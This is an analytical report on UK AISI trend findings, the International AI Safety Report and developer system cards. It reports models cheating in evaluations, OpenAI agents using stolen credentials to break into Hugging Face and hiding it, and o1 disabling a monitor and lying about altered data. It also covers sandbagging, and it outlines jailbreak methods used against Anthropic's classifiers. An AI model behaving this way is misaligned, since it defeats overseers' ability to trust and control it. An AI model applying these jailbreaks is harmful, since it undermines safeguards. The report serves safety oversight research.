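The tests could not settle the question because the tasks had become too easy. The longest task was 12 hours, and both models solved the six longest almost every time. When a model solves every long task, the results don't show where its success rate starts to fall. A horizon of 12 hours and one of 100 hours then fit almost equally well, so the upper end of the estimate is very uncertain.

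Harder tests have had the same problem. Zero Energy, the simulated network that both Astra models solved in every completed run, took UK AISI five months to build. According to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The jump is large, even allowing for the unintended extra access, but it isn't enough to calculate a doubling time, because a test that one model always fails and the next always passes doesn't show how much progress happened.

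The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quoted UK AISI's view that progress since April 2026 was "striking" and that there was no evidence the acceleration would slow down. The claim of striking progress is well supported, but the claim about a slowdown is weaker than it sounds because the models have outgrown the tests that might reveal one.

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned a parliamentary committee that AI could come to improve itself without human control. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* traced his comments to UK AISI's cyber doubling times. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* instead traced them to a letter in which UK AISI pointed to companies' growing use of AI to build their next models. The cyber results are at most indirect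 evidence that AI could come to improve itself, since finding a flaw in a network is a different skill from designing a better model. UK AISI described its belief that capabilities could outpace oversight as "highly uncertain".

### How far to trust the trends

In the UK government's announcement of the December report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, chief technology officer Jade Leung called the report the strongest evidence any government body had yet made public on the speed of AI progress. That may be true, since few governments have tested so many models for so long. But outsiders cannot check most of the results, because UK AISI withheld its methods for the high-risk tests and did not publish the scores behind the charts, which a reader would need to remove a doubtful model and refit a line. The May post is easier to check because it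 names its two newest models and gives the range of results from leaving models out.

A best-so-far line reflects luck as well as ability. If ten equally capable models took the same test, the highest score would on average be about 1.5 standard errors above their true level. Luck could therefore add several points to a trend, but not the 40 points gained on apprentice-level tasks. The choice of model versions, by contrast, makes progress look slower than it was. For some models released before 2025, UK AISI tested a later version but plotted it at the original release date, so the early part of the line is too high.

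Better testing software can also raise scores without any improvement in the model. UK AISI spent two weeks improving the agent software around one leading model, and its success rate on a set of practice cyber tasks rose by 9.8 percentage points. The improved agent also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens the original needed. If newer models ran with better software than older ones, some of the measured progress would come from the software. On SWE-bench, a public set of software tasks, UK AISI found that the newest model with basic software had historically performed worse than the previous generation's best agent.

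A fixed token limit can also hide some progress. The December report acknowledges that UK AISI may underestimate the most that models can do, partly because it does not give them as much computing power as they could use.

Models could also hide progress by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI found that some models could do this when told to. It then used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests and found no model reasoning openly about underperforming. This is reassuring about the past scores, but the search would miss a model that underperformed without writing about it.

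### No second edition yet

UK AISI said in December 2025 that it would publish regular editions of the report. By early December 2026 it had apparently not published a second edition, but had updated individual trends in separate posts, such as those on cyber time horizons and open-weight models. The published figures for self-replication and for the time needed to jailbreak a model still describe systems released by October 2025.

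UK AISI has since started tracking whether people can still catch an AI agent that misbehaves. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this possible weakened during the institute's tests of unreleased models, some faster than the researchers had expected.

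## What the International AI Safety Report concludes about dangerous capabilities

UK AISI also helps to run the International AI Safety Report, a much broader publication that reviews research on general-purpose AI. The report assesses what existing evidence supports, including evidence from the institutes, and involves no new testing. Governments at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 asked for the report. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner, chairs it.

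*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, 2024) presented the work of 75 experts in May 2024. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025 and was written by 96 experts. Two short updates came out that autumn because, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025), significant changes could happen within months or even weeks. The October update covered capabilities and risks, and the November update, also called *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), covered safeguards and risk management. The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026 and drew on more than 100 experts. No later update appears to have followed by early December 2026.

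| Edition | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyber-attacks | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | "do not present a clear current threat" (biology only) | "no substantial evidence yet" that AI can automate sophisticated tasks | "no significant loss of control risk" from current systems |
| January 2025 | "more evidence for risks such as cyber and biological attacks" | The same phrase | Companies investing in agents that act "with little or no human oversight" |
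| October 2025 | "new challenges across biological risks" | The same sentence adds "cyber security" | The same sentence adds "oversight of AI systems themselves" |
| February 2026 | Tests "could not rule out the possibility" of real help to novices | AI systems "being used in real-world cyberattacks" | "dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment" |

### Who writes it

Each participating government nominates an expert to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. The independent writers decide what goes in, and Bengio is ultimately responsible for the text. About 30 governments supported the process, but the interim report and both full editions carry a disclaimer that they need not represent those governments' views. The reports do not recommend policies.

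UK AISI shares the secretariat with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In 2026 it supplied nine of the 14 named staff.

The United States, where most leading developers are based, is no longer on the panel. An official from the Department of Commerce, which oversees NIST and therefore US AISI, sat on it in 2024 and 2025. According to Bengio's abstract, 29 nations nominated panel members for the 2026 edition. The United States is the only one missing from the earlier 30. American academics still help write the report and advise on it.

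Bengio kept AI companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others reviewed drafts starting with the January 2025 report, and OpenAI joined the reviewers for the 2026 report.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The interim report said AI might help someone make a biological weapon by giving more people the necessary information and expertise, or by letting skilled people make something worse than was possible before. On wider access, it noted that much of the information was already easy to find, and that an attacker would still need practical skill to produce, weaponise and deliver the agent. The few uplift studies had mixed results, and none had measured help with laboratory work. It was also unsettled how much extra access to information would be dangerous, so even a good study would have had no agreed standard for judging its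 result.

The report did not assess chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons because it found too little research on them. Its judgement that there was no clear current threat therefore covers only biological weapons.

In the same month, UK AISI found that most of the five unnamed models it tested matched experts on science questions. This is compatible with that finding, because UK AISI's test measured knowledge, not uplift. But someone who read only the interim report could easily have underestimated how much the models already knew.

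The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report renamed the chapter "Dual use science risks" to "Biological and chemical attacks". Bengio wrote in a note to that edition that progress in science and programming had produced more evidence for such risks. In US AISI's November 2024 biology tests, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than the biologists on only one of five question sets.

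The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio et al.) states that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Because the companies were acting under uncertainty, their decisions do not measure how much help the models gave.

The wording also shows a change in the burden of proof. The 2024 report focused on whether anyone had shown a threat, and nobody had. The 2026 report emphasized that companies could not show there was none. Both statements could be true of the same model. "Could not rule out" applies equally to a dangerous model and to a harmless one that somebody tested badly. The companies' decisions to add safeguards are still some evidence of danger, because safeguards cost money and inconvenience legitimate users, which gave the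 companies a commercial reason to conclude that their models were harmless.

The 2026 report remained cautious about real-world risk. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*, it found that AI systems can produce laboratory instructions and help troubleshoot experiments, but that their effect on that risk is still substantially uncertain because such weapons are hard to make in practice. UK AISI's trend report, published two months earlier, supports both findings. Frontier models helped non-experts write feasible protocols for recovering a virus, but writing a protocol is only one step towards a weapon.

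The 2024 interim report recorded agreement among experts that models able to interpret images would be better at troubleshooting laboratory work, but noted that nobody had tested this. UK AISI's later tests with laboratory photographs bore out the prediction, with a model beating experts in most of them.

### Cyber-attacks

Bengio's interim report, published in May 2024, found that the models of early 2024 could solve basic security challenges and hack a highly insecure website. They appeared unable to carry out attacks with several steps, which the report attributed to a lack of planning ability. Models that could plan might navigate complex networks and pursue long attacks without human guidance. UK AISI's test results from the same month closely matched this description, with models making little progress beyond high-school challenges.

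Writing of the January 2025 edition finished on 5 December 2024, just over two weeks after the institutes published their joint report on Claude and 13 days before they published their report on o1. Neither test would have justified stronger wording than "more evidence", since the models failed most of the apprentice-level tasks.

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues cited security analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI tools "to assist in cyber operations". In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio gave the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, being used in cyber-attacks in late 2025, allegedly by a group sponsored by the Chinese state. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* adds that an AI agent had placed in the top 5% of teams in a major security competition, and that underground markets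 were selling ready-made AI attack tools.

Reported cases of misuse are better evidence of harm than any benchmark, but they come from a narrow set of observers. A company can see misuse of its own service but not what somebody does with an open-weight model on a private computer, so the reports probably undercount the real cases by an unknown amount.

BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* also uses the institutes' tests. It repeats the finding from UK AISI's own trend report that models now complete half of the institute's apprentice-level tasks, so it does not independently confirm the result.

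The May 2024 edition found no substantial evidence of AI automation that could tip the cybersecurity balance towards attackers. In 2026 there was still too little data to tell whether attackers or defenders had gained more from AI, according to The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*. Tests on simulated networks cannot answer this question because they measure only one side.

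Two months after the report's 2026 edition, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. This made the 2024 statement about multi-step attacks out of date. The 2026 statement that attackers were using AI for assistance remained true, but it no longer described what the best model could do alone against a weakly defended network.

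### Loss of control

The interim report defined loss of control as a future in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain advanced AI agents, even when they are clearly causing harm. Most experts agreed that the systems of 2024 were too limited to pose this risk. Experts disagreed about later systems. Some thought the scenario implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention.

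The International AI Safety Report based part of its argument about loss of control on mathematical models of idealised agents that plan well. In these models, many agents resist interference, gather resources and avoid being switched off, because doing so helps them reach their goals. Most of this work assumes that the agent has a random goal, whereas developers have considerable influence over what their systems pursue. The report cited cases in which AI systems had learned to create false beliefs in people because it helped them achieve an objective, but it described the overall empirical support for the mathematical findings as weak. It also noted that an irreversible loss of control need not be catastrophic, since computer viruses have spread beyond anyone's control for decades without bringing down the internet.

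The reassuring verdict on current systems depended on their limited abilities. Those limits showed in UK AISI's May 2024 snapshot, in which no model finished a software task that would take an expert four hours or more. The International AI Safety Report named four abilities that would raise the risk most: exploiting software flaws, persuasion, automating AI research, and self-replication. The institutes have since published tests of all four. Success rates on UK AISI's simplified self-replication tasks had risen steeply by summer 2025, so the 2024 reassurance was less well supported before the 2026 edition came out.

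The first full edition, published in January 2025, and the October 2025 update both drew attention to AI models' growing autonomy. The first edition noted that many companies were investing in agents. The update linked new challenges for oversight to training methods that let models reason step by step and work alone for longer.

In the 2026 edition's list of key developments, Bengio and colleagues reported that models had more often distinguished test settings from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations. The list contains no claim that any system had escaped control. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* summarised the wider position as a continuing risk while systems get better at working autonomously. Bengio told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and the article listed early signs of deception, cheating and awareness of being tested.

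Later results supported the report's warning about tests. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that every model it had checked for cheating had tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations. The evidence on sabotage was more reassuring, since in April Souly and colleagues had found no confirmed cases.

In one of the incidents of July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal security test used stolen or compromised credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to the test. The International AI Safety Report has not covered the incident, but a newer body, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published a report on it on 21 September. The panel has 40 members, and Bengio is a co-chair. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* quotes Bengio's view that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it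 and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

The panel's language is much stronger than anything in the 2026 edition. According to ABC Color's *El jaqueo de OpenAI a Hugging Face refleja pérdida de control* (2026), the panel called the agents' conduct malicious because they had identified the actions as unauthorised in their written reasoning, took them anyway, and tried to hide them. Hindustan Times called spontaneous malice unlikely.

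Part of the difference comes from a change of definition. The panel defines loss of control as any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The Hugging Face attack does not meet the interim report's definition, because people stopped it, but it comes much closer to meeting the panel's, since stopping one attack late does not show that people could reliably stop the next. The evidence became more serious between 2024 and 2026, but a reader who compares only the wording will overestimate by how much.

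### How the writers state uncertainty

The numbers in the interim report are mostly about inputs. If recent trends continued, some models would by the end of 2026 use 40 to 100 times as much computing power in training as the largest models published in 2023, and would use it three to 20 times more efficiently. Multiplying the low ends and the high ends gives the combined range:

40 × 3 = 120

100 × 20 = 2,000

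That range is wide, but anyone can check it later. The International AI Safety Report gave no probabilities for biological attacks, cyber-attacks or loss of control. It described who believed what and how strong the evidence was, and warned that expert opinion about loss of control could not replace research. There was no agreed method for estimating such probabilities, so a number would have implied more precision than the evidence supported.

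In the 2024 interim report, panel members who still disagreed after Bengio and the secretariat had tried to reach consensus could have their views printed at the end. Only Ireland's Ciarán Seoighe did so. He thought the tone was excessively negative and worried that readers would think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. He also called the absence of human-rights assessments a significant omission. Neither full edition lists a similar section in its contents. The 2025 contributors said they still disagreed on "several questions, minor and major", but readers of the full editions cannot tell which governments' nominees disagree.

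Bengio and colleagues described three ways AI progress could go through 2030. It could slow or plateau if data or energy ran short, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems began to speed up AI research. They added scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to make these possibilities more specific.

A forecast that ranges from a plateau to dramatic acceleration can hardly be wrong, so it is of limited use for planning. Its useful part is the conditions attached to each outcome, because people can watch for them. In November 2026, UK AISI pointed to one such condition when it noted companies' growing use of AI to build their next models.

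Rounded figures can hide as much as a wide span does. The 2026 edition reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. If the earlier figure was close to 10 minutes, the length of task doubled about every seven and a half months:

12 / log₂(30 / 10) ≈ 7.6

If it was really four minutes, the doubling time was much shorter:

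12 / log₂(30 / 4) ≈ 4.1

The second answer is close to the 4.2 months that UK AISI calculated from METR's data on software tasks. "Under 10 minutes" is accurate in both cases, but the two rates lead to very different expectations for the following year.

### Late, generic or rightly cautious

The report comes out late, as its writers concede. In an article about the October update, later quoted by Transformer, they wrote that the field was "advancing far too fast for a single annual report". The first full edition already had this problem. OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model after the writing closed, and Bengio had to add a note saying that the risk assessments predated them. One result was a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach.

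Consensus is only part of the explanation. The writers depend on published research, which takes time to appear, and they need a cut-off date and several rounds of review. A single author who stopped writing on 5 December would also have missed o3. The panel's influence also seems to have weakened. In 2024 the chair sought the panel's consensus, while in 2026 the panel gave only technical feedback and the writers adopted comments where they thought it appropriate.

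More than one source has criticized the report as too general. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response from the field of system safety, called the January 2025 conclusions comprehensive and informative but objected that the edition concentrated on technical ways to reduce risk. It also argued that reliability is not the same as safety, because a model can do exactly what its developer specified every time and still cause harm if someone uses it for a purpose that nobody should have approved. Seoighe similarly asked for more on society and regulation.

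The criticism applies better to the report as a whole than to the chapters on dangerous capabilities, where the open questions are largely technical, such as whether a model can finish an attack. The second edition did not fully answer it. The November 2025 update covered non-technical risk management, but the 2026 edition then narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition was intended to be complemented by the UN panel's work.

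The report's record supports its caution. The interim report's statements about cyber-attacks and the limits of current agents matched UK AISI's tests from the same month. It also noted that attackers could usually get round safeguards with low to moderate effort, and UK AISI's relatively basic jailbreaks worked on all four models it tested. The phrase "more evidence" in Bengio's January 2025 note fitted the scores that the two institutes published around that date. None of these comparisons shows a clear overstatement of what models could do at the time. Later models sometimes exceeded what the report described, as Mythos Preview did when it completed an attack in April 2026.

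 Where events overtook the text, they did so in the other direction, as Mythos Preview's completed attack did in April 2026.

That record counts against only part of Seoighe's complaint. Capabilities rose faster than the cautious wording might have led readers to expect, but he was objecting to the impression that nothing people did would matter, and test scores cannot settle that objection.

The report is more useful to a government without its own safety institute than to UK AISI. Most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models, according to a UN panel's preliminary findings, covered in The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. But the report's statements about capabilities may be out of date, so a government needs to check them against newer tests before relying on them.

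Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": acting early can lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for firm evidence can leave society exposed. The UN panel also warned in July 2026 that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel used a faster format for its September publication, which appeared about two months after the Hugging Face attack but drew its warnings largely from that one episode. Bengio helps to lead both bodies, so readers should not treat their agreement as two independent opinions.

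## How the institutes' disclosures compare with developers' system cards

The public usually learns about a new model's risks from its developer first. When OpenAI and Anthropic release a major model, they publish a system card, or an addendum to one, that describes their own safety tests and sometimes the work of outside testers. The institutes' findings may be published weeks later, be described only by the developer, or never appear. The two models that US AISI and UK AISI tested together in 2024 allow the most direct comparison, because the developer and the institutes each published an account of them.

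### Two accounts of o1

OpenAI (2024) published its card for o1 on 5 December, the day it released the model. The card includes ratings under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risks. OpenAI rates each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and autonomy. It can deploy a model only if the rating after safety measures is medium or lower. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group rated o1 medium overall.

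| Domain | OpenAI, 5 December 2024 | US AISI and UK AISI, 18 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Over 100 capture-the-flag challenges, 12 attempts each: 46% (high school), 13% (university), 13% (professional) | Cybench, ten attempts each: 45%. UK tasks: 79% (non-expert), 36% or 46% (apprentice) |
| Biology | Questions on making biological weapons, comparisons with experts, fixing laboratory protocols | Five sets of questions on ordinary laboratory research; UK findings withheld |
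| Software and AI development | 40.9% on SWE-bench Verified; a medal in about 24% of machine-learning competitions | 48% on MLAgentBench; 50% on UK software tasks |
| Safeguards | Four jailbreak tests and a public competition | Not tested |
| Persuasion | More persuasive than a random human argument about 80–90% of the time | Not tested |
| Stated conclusion | Medium risk overall; low for cyber and autonomy | Largely on par with earlier models, except in cryptography; no judgement on release |

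OpenAI found that o1 did worse than its predecessor, o1-preview, on cyber challenges at every level. o1 solved 46% of high-school challenges against 50% for o1-preview, 13% of university ones against 25%, and 13% of professional ones against 16%. But US AISI found that o1 did better, solving 45% of the institute's challenges against 35% for o1-preview.

OpenAI attributed the shortfall largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following. The institutes had similar problems with o1, but their fixes to the agent may have partly solved them. US AISI also allowed 100 messages per attempt, compared with OpenAI's 60 rounds of tool use, and o1 kept solving challenges late in an attempt. The mix of tasks also matters, since most of o1's lead in the American test came from cryptography. OpenAI's "low" rating for cyber is consistent with both results, because o1 failed most of the harder challenges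 in each test.

In biology, both documents use the same 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols. US AISI kept the multiple-choice answers and gave the models software tools. OpenAI removed the answer choices and had 19 scientists with PhDs answer the questions as a new baseline. The median scientist scored 42% and the group's consensus answers scored 57%. Every model scored below both. US AISI also found that o1 did worse than experts on the multiple-choice version.

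OpenAI's other biology tests dealt much more directly with weapons. It asked o1 long questions about the stages of making a biological threat, from acquiring an agent to releasing it, and had 46 biology experts compare the model's answers with those of human experts. A version of o1 without safety training won 75% of the comparisons on accuracy. OpenAI rated the risk medium because o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. It wrote that the model would not enable non-experts to make one, because they would lack laboratory skills, but the card describes no test with non-experts.

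In biology, US AISI published results only on ordinary research tasks, and UK AISI published none. The public therefore learned more about o1 and biological weapons from OpenAI than from either government. The same is true of nuclear weapons, which the institutes' report does not cover. OpenAI had nine specialists probe the model, but it used no classified information and wrote that a full evaluation would need the Department of Energy.

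OpenAI's card includes software results from METR, the research organisation that supplied many of UK AISI's agent tasks. After METR adapted its agent to o1, the model did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about as well as people who had two hours per task. Even with the adapted agent, METR estimated that about 70% of the failures were probably spurious, including cases where o1 misused its tools. UK AISI scored o1 17 points below the upgraded Claude on software engineering. METR's comparison favours o1 because Claude ran with METR's basic agent, while UK AISI's probably favours Claude because UK AISI made only basic repairs to its agent for o1. The real difference is probably smaller than either result suggests.

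Only OpenAI published results on how well o1's safeguards worked. One of its tests scores how safely a model responds to the most effective 10% of known jailbreaks for each request, on a scale from 0 to 1. o1 scored 0.72 and GPT-4o scored 0.22. In a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, however, 6% of attempts to get harmful text from o1 succeeded, compared with about 3.5% for GPT-4o. OpenAI said this was because o1 gave longer and more detailed answers once someone had got past its refusals.

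That 6% looks tiny beside the 98% compliance rate that UK AISI had reported for the upgraded Claude a few weeks earlier. But Gray Swan counted successful attempts, while UK AISI counted requests that succeeded at least once in five attempts. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, the chances of at least one success in five attempts and in 50 would be:

1 − 0.94^5 ≈ 0.27

1 − 0.94^50 ≈ 0.95

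The attackers also differed in skill and method.

### Two accounts of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* (2024) covers the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic assessed severe risks under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASL). A model at ASL-3 needs stronger safeguards and security than one at ASL-2. Anthropic concluded that the upgraded Sonnet did not need ASL-3 protection, but published no scores from the tests it based this on.

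| Domain | Anthropic, October 2024 | US AISI and UK AISI, 19 November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Tests of knowledge and of help to non-experts; "improved performance", no scores | Slightly above experts on one of five question sets; UK findings withheld |
| Cyber | Capture-the-flag challenges; improved on "certain types", no scores | 32.5% on Cybench; 36% on UK apprentice tasks |
| Software and AI development | 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified; 78% on its own coding test | 57% on MLAgentBench; 66% on UK software tasks |
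| Safeguards | Refused 89.2% of a set of toxic prompts; no jailbreak scores | Complied with 98% of harmful requests within five attempts, using a jailbreak |
| Stated conclusion | ASL-3 safeguards not required | No judgement on release |

Anthropic gave precise results for commercial skills, reporting for example that Claude solved 46.0% of simulated airline customer-service cases, but it did not disclose what share of security challenges Claude solved or how close it came to ASL-3. The institutes' joint report included numbers on hacking and jailbreaks that Anthropic had left out. Anthropic also tested whether Claude improved non-experts' performance on tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but it published no result, and the institutes ran no such test.

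The upgraded Claude improved more on Anthropic's coding tests than on UK AISI's. It scored 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified, almost 16 points above the June version's 33.4%, but gained about 2 points on UK AISI's software tasks. The tasks differ, and one unusual family of tasks lowered the upgraded model's average in the UK AISI tests. Anthropic also probably knew better than an outside tester how to get good results from its own model.

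GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, is the only benchmark that appears in both documents. Anthropic reported 65.0% and UK AISI 60.6%. Anthropic used a subset called Diamond, while UK AISI did not specify which questions it used, so the gap may come from differences in the questions as well as the prompts.

Anthropic's safeguard results are harder to interpret. The upgraded Claude refused 89.2% of toxic prompts, down from 96.4% for the June version, but it also wrongly refused fewer harmless ones (5.3%, down from 11.0%). These tests used real conversations without deliberate jailbreaks. Anthropic wrote that both new models struggled with requests framed as fiction or role-play, but gave no rate. The warning was useful because attackers often use such framings, but readers could not have inferred from it that a known jailbreak would work on almost every request.

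*Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, an entry in the MIT-hosted AI Agent Index, lists Anthropic's conclusion that the model was ASL-2, which Anthropic published without the supporting scores. The institutes did publish scores from their tests, but the entry describes the outside testing as "Results reported but no statements about safety or appropriateness to release".

### A sentence in the card, then a wait

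Anthropic and OpenAI both had the institutes' initial findings before release, but each mentioned the tests in a single sentence with no results. Anthropic's sentence is 39 words long and appears twice. OpenAI's is 46 words long and ends by noting that the tests were "not included in this report". Both sentences contain the phrase "as part of our continued effort to partner with external experts". OpenAI may have borrowed Anthropic's phrasing, or the institutes may have suggested it to both.

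OpenAI's omission is more surprising, because the same card has detailed findings from METR and from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. OpenAI summarised METR's findings even though METR had not yet published its full report either. The institutes may have wanted to publish their own findings first, but neither they nor OpenAI gave a reason in these documents.

The institutes published their findings 28 days after Anthropic released the upgraded Claude and 13 days after OpenAI released o1. Until then, a company choosing a model had only the developer's account. The delay mattered more for Claude, because the missing results included the jailbreaks. The delay gave the institutes time to check their work, but they did not remove every error, as the two different apprentice-level scores for o1 show.

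The institutes never published a separate report on some tests. UK AISI tested the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, and Anthropic mentioned the test in its model card. But *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute's list of posts up to October 2026, contains no post about it. The institutes published scores for the June model only as a comparison in their November report.

### Findings that came through developers

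No title or summary on UK AISI's list names a tested model between the o1 report of 18 December 2024 and an entry dated 26 November 2025. Developers still gave the institutes models to test during that period, and Anthropic described some of the results itself.

Anthropic published *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* on 12 September 2025. The next day, UK AISI published its own post on its work with Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's post is about Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks. Both institutes tested several versions of the system on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and continued testing afterwards.

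Anthropic described five kinds of result in a little over 200 words:

- The testers got past early classifiers by adding false statements, such as a claim that a person had already reviewed the material. Anthropic fixed this.
- They built a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges from the classifiers. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards in response, since a narrow fix would have left similar attacks open.
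- They disguised requests with codes and substituted characters, which led Anthropic to improve its detection.
- They broke harmful text into pieces that looked harmless separately, and Anthropic changed its filters.
- They built software that improves attacks automatically and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using this result to improve its safeguards.

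These are serious findings, and a developer that only wanted good publicity could have left out the redesign. But Anthropic gave no success rates, did not say how long any attack took to find, and did not separate the British findings from the American ones, so readers cannot tell whether the safeguards had become hard to break or only harder than before.

Three months later, UK AISI published numbers of this kind in its trend report. It gave the times an expert needed to jailbreak two models but did not name the models, whereas Anthropic had named its models without giving numbers. Readers could not combine the two accounts because they do not show whether either of UK AISI's models was Claude.

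Developers have since published some of the institutes' numbers. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 gives UK AISI's scores for that model and GPT-5.4 on expert-level security challenges, with margins of error. It also reports fewer completed attacks on a simulated company network than UK AISI later reported, but the differences could be due to chance, so this is weak evidence of slanted reporting. The card was otherwise more useful than UK AISI's own posts for finding exact scores.

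In 2026, UK AISI also reported in its own words on the conduct of named models, including Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Public account of the institutes' findings | Numbers | Who chose the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Mention in Anthropic's model card | None | Anthropic |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Joint report after 28 days | Detailed scores | The institutes |
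| o1 | Joint report after 13 days | Detailed scores | The institutes |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (safeguards) | Anthropic's post of September 2025 | None | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's system card, then UK AISI's posts | Scores, some with margins of error | OpenAI, then UK AISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 (unsanctioned actions) | UK AISI's incident report and follow-up | Counts and rates | UK AISI |
| GPT-6 Astra (unsanctioned actions) | UK AISI's post and paper | Rates | UK AISI |

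When a developer includes the institutes' results in its system card, readers get them without waiting, but the developer decides which results to include and how to describe them. The institutes' own publications give readers an independent account, but readers may have to make decisions before it appears.

### How much access the institutes had

*Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, an online forum post about the June 2024 model, argued that UK AISI seemed to have had only very shallow access. It reasoned that Anthropic would have mentioned any deeper access, and pointed out that Anthropic had described its methods for getting answers without refusals as internal. This is an argument from silence, and one sentence in a model card is thin evidence. The concern is still reasonable, because a tester who meets a refusal learns little about what the model could do. The post added that Google DeepMind had let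 outside testers turn safety filters down or off.

US AISI seems to have had better access to the upgraded Claude in October 2024, since its automated grader was a version of the model with its tendency to refuse removed. The o1 test was more constrained because the early version the institutes received used tools badly.

US AISI and UK AISI probably could not see o1's hidden reasoning. In November, they described models writing out their reasoning before each action, but they omitted this step from their otherwise similar description in December. Apollo Research had no access to the hidden reasoning and had to ask o1 for short summaries of it. METR did not know which tool-use formats OpenAI had trained the model on.

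By September 2025, Anthropic was giving the institutes much more access and information. They received versions of its models that ranged from completely unprotected to fully protected, and "helpful-only" versions that did not refuse. Anthropic also gave them details of how the safeguards worked, a list of known weaknesses, the rules for what the classifiers should block, and direct access to the classifiers' scores. At critical times, the teams were in contact every day.

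Attacks are much easier to develop when testers can see the scores, because they can tell whether a small change to a request made it look more or less suspicious. An ordinary attacker sees only whether the model answered. A jailbreak found using the scores therefore proves that a weakness exists, but not that an ordinary attacker would find it in a similar amount of time. This matters less to a developer that wants to fix the weakness before release.

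UK AISI's access has since extended beyond models and their filters to the internal monitors that frontier AI companies use, and in July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking those monitors. The list also includes partnerships with Google DeepMind (December 2025) and Microsoft (May 2026). However, no title or summary on the list names a Google or Microsoft model that the institute has tested, so a partnership does not necessarily lead to a public result.

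### Methods, numbers, failures and omissions

The institutes' 2024 reports give more detail on methods than the developers' system cards do. They describe each step of the agent software, the tools, the limits on each attempt and the settings for sampling answers, and US AISI printed the full instructions for its automated grader. OpenAI gives some of this detail, such as the number of attempts, the limit on tool use and the wording of a sample task. Anthropic's addendum names the kinds of security challenge it used but not how many there were or how many attempts the model had. Of these tests, US AISI's Cybench test would be the easiest for outsiders to repeat, because its challenges are public.

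The institutes' numbers are also more detailed. US AISI published every model's success rate on every Cybench challenge, so readers can check whether one model's lead over another depends on a single lucky success. OpenAI's cyber scores are averages over groups of challenges, and readers do not know how many challenges each group contains. But OpenAI covered many more subjects than US AISI did.

The institutes published more damaging results than OpenAI on jailbreaks, but OpenAI published more damaging results on behaviour, including Apollo Research's tests of o1. When o1 had strong instructions to pursue a goal and believed a monitoring system would shut it down, it tried to disable that system in 5% of cases. In another test, it secretly altered data to suit its goal in 19% of cases, and it usually denied what it had done when asked. These scenarios made deception the best strategy, so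 the rates are weak evidence of how o1 behaves in ordinary use. The institutes' report on o1 has no tests of this kind.

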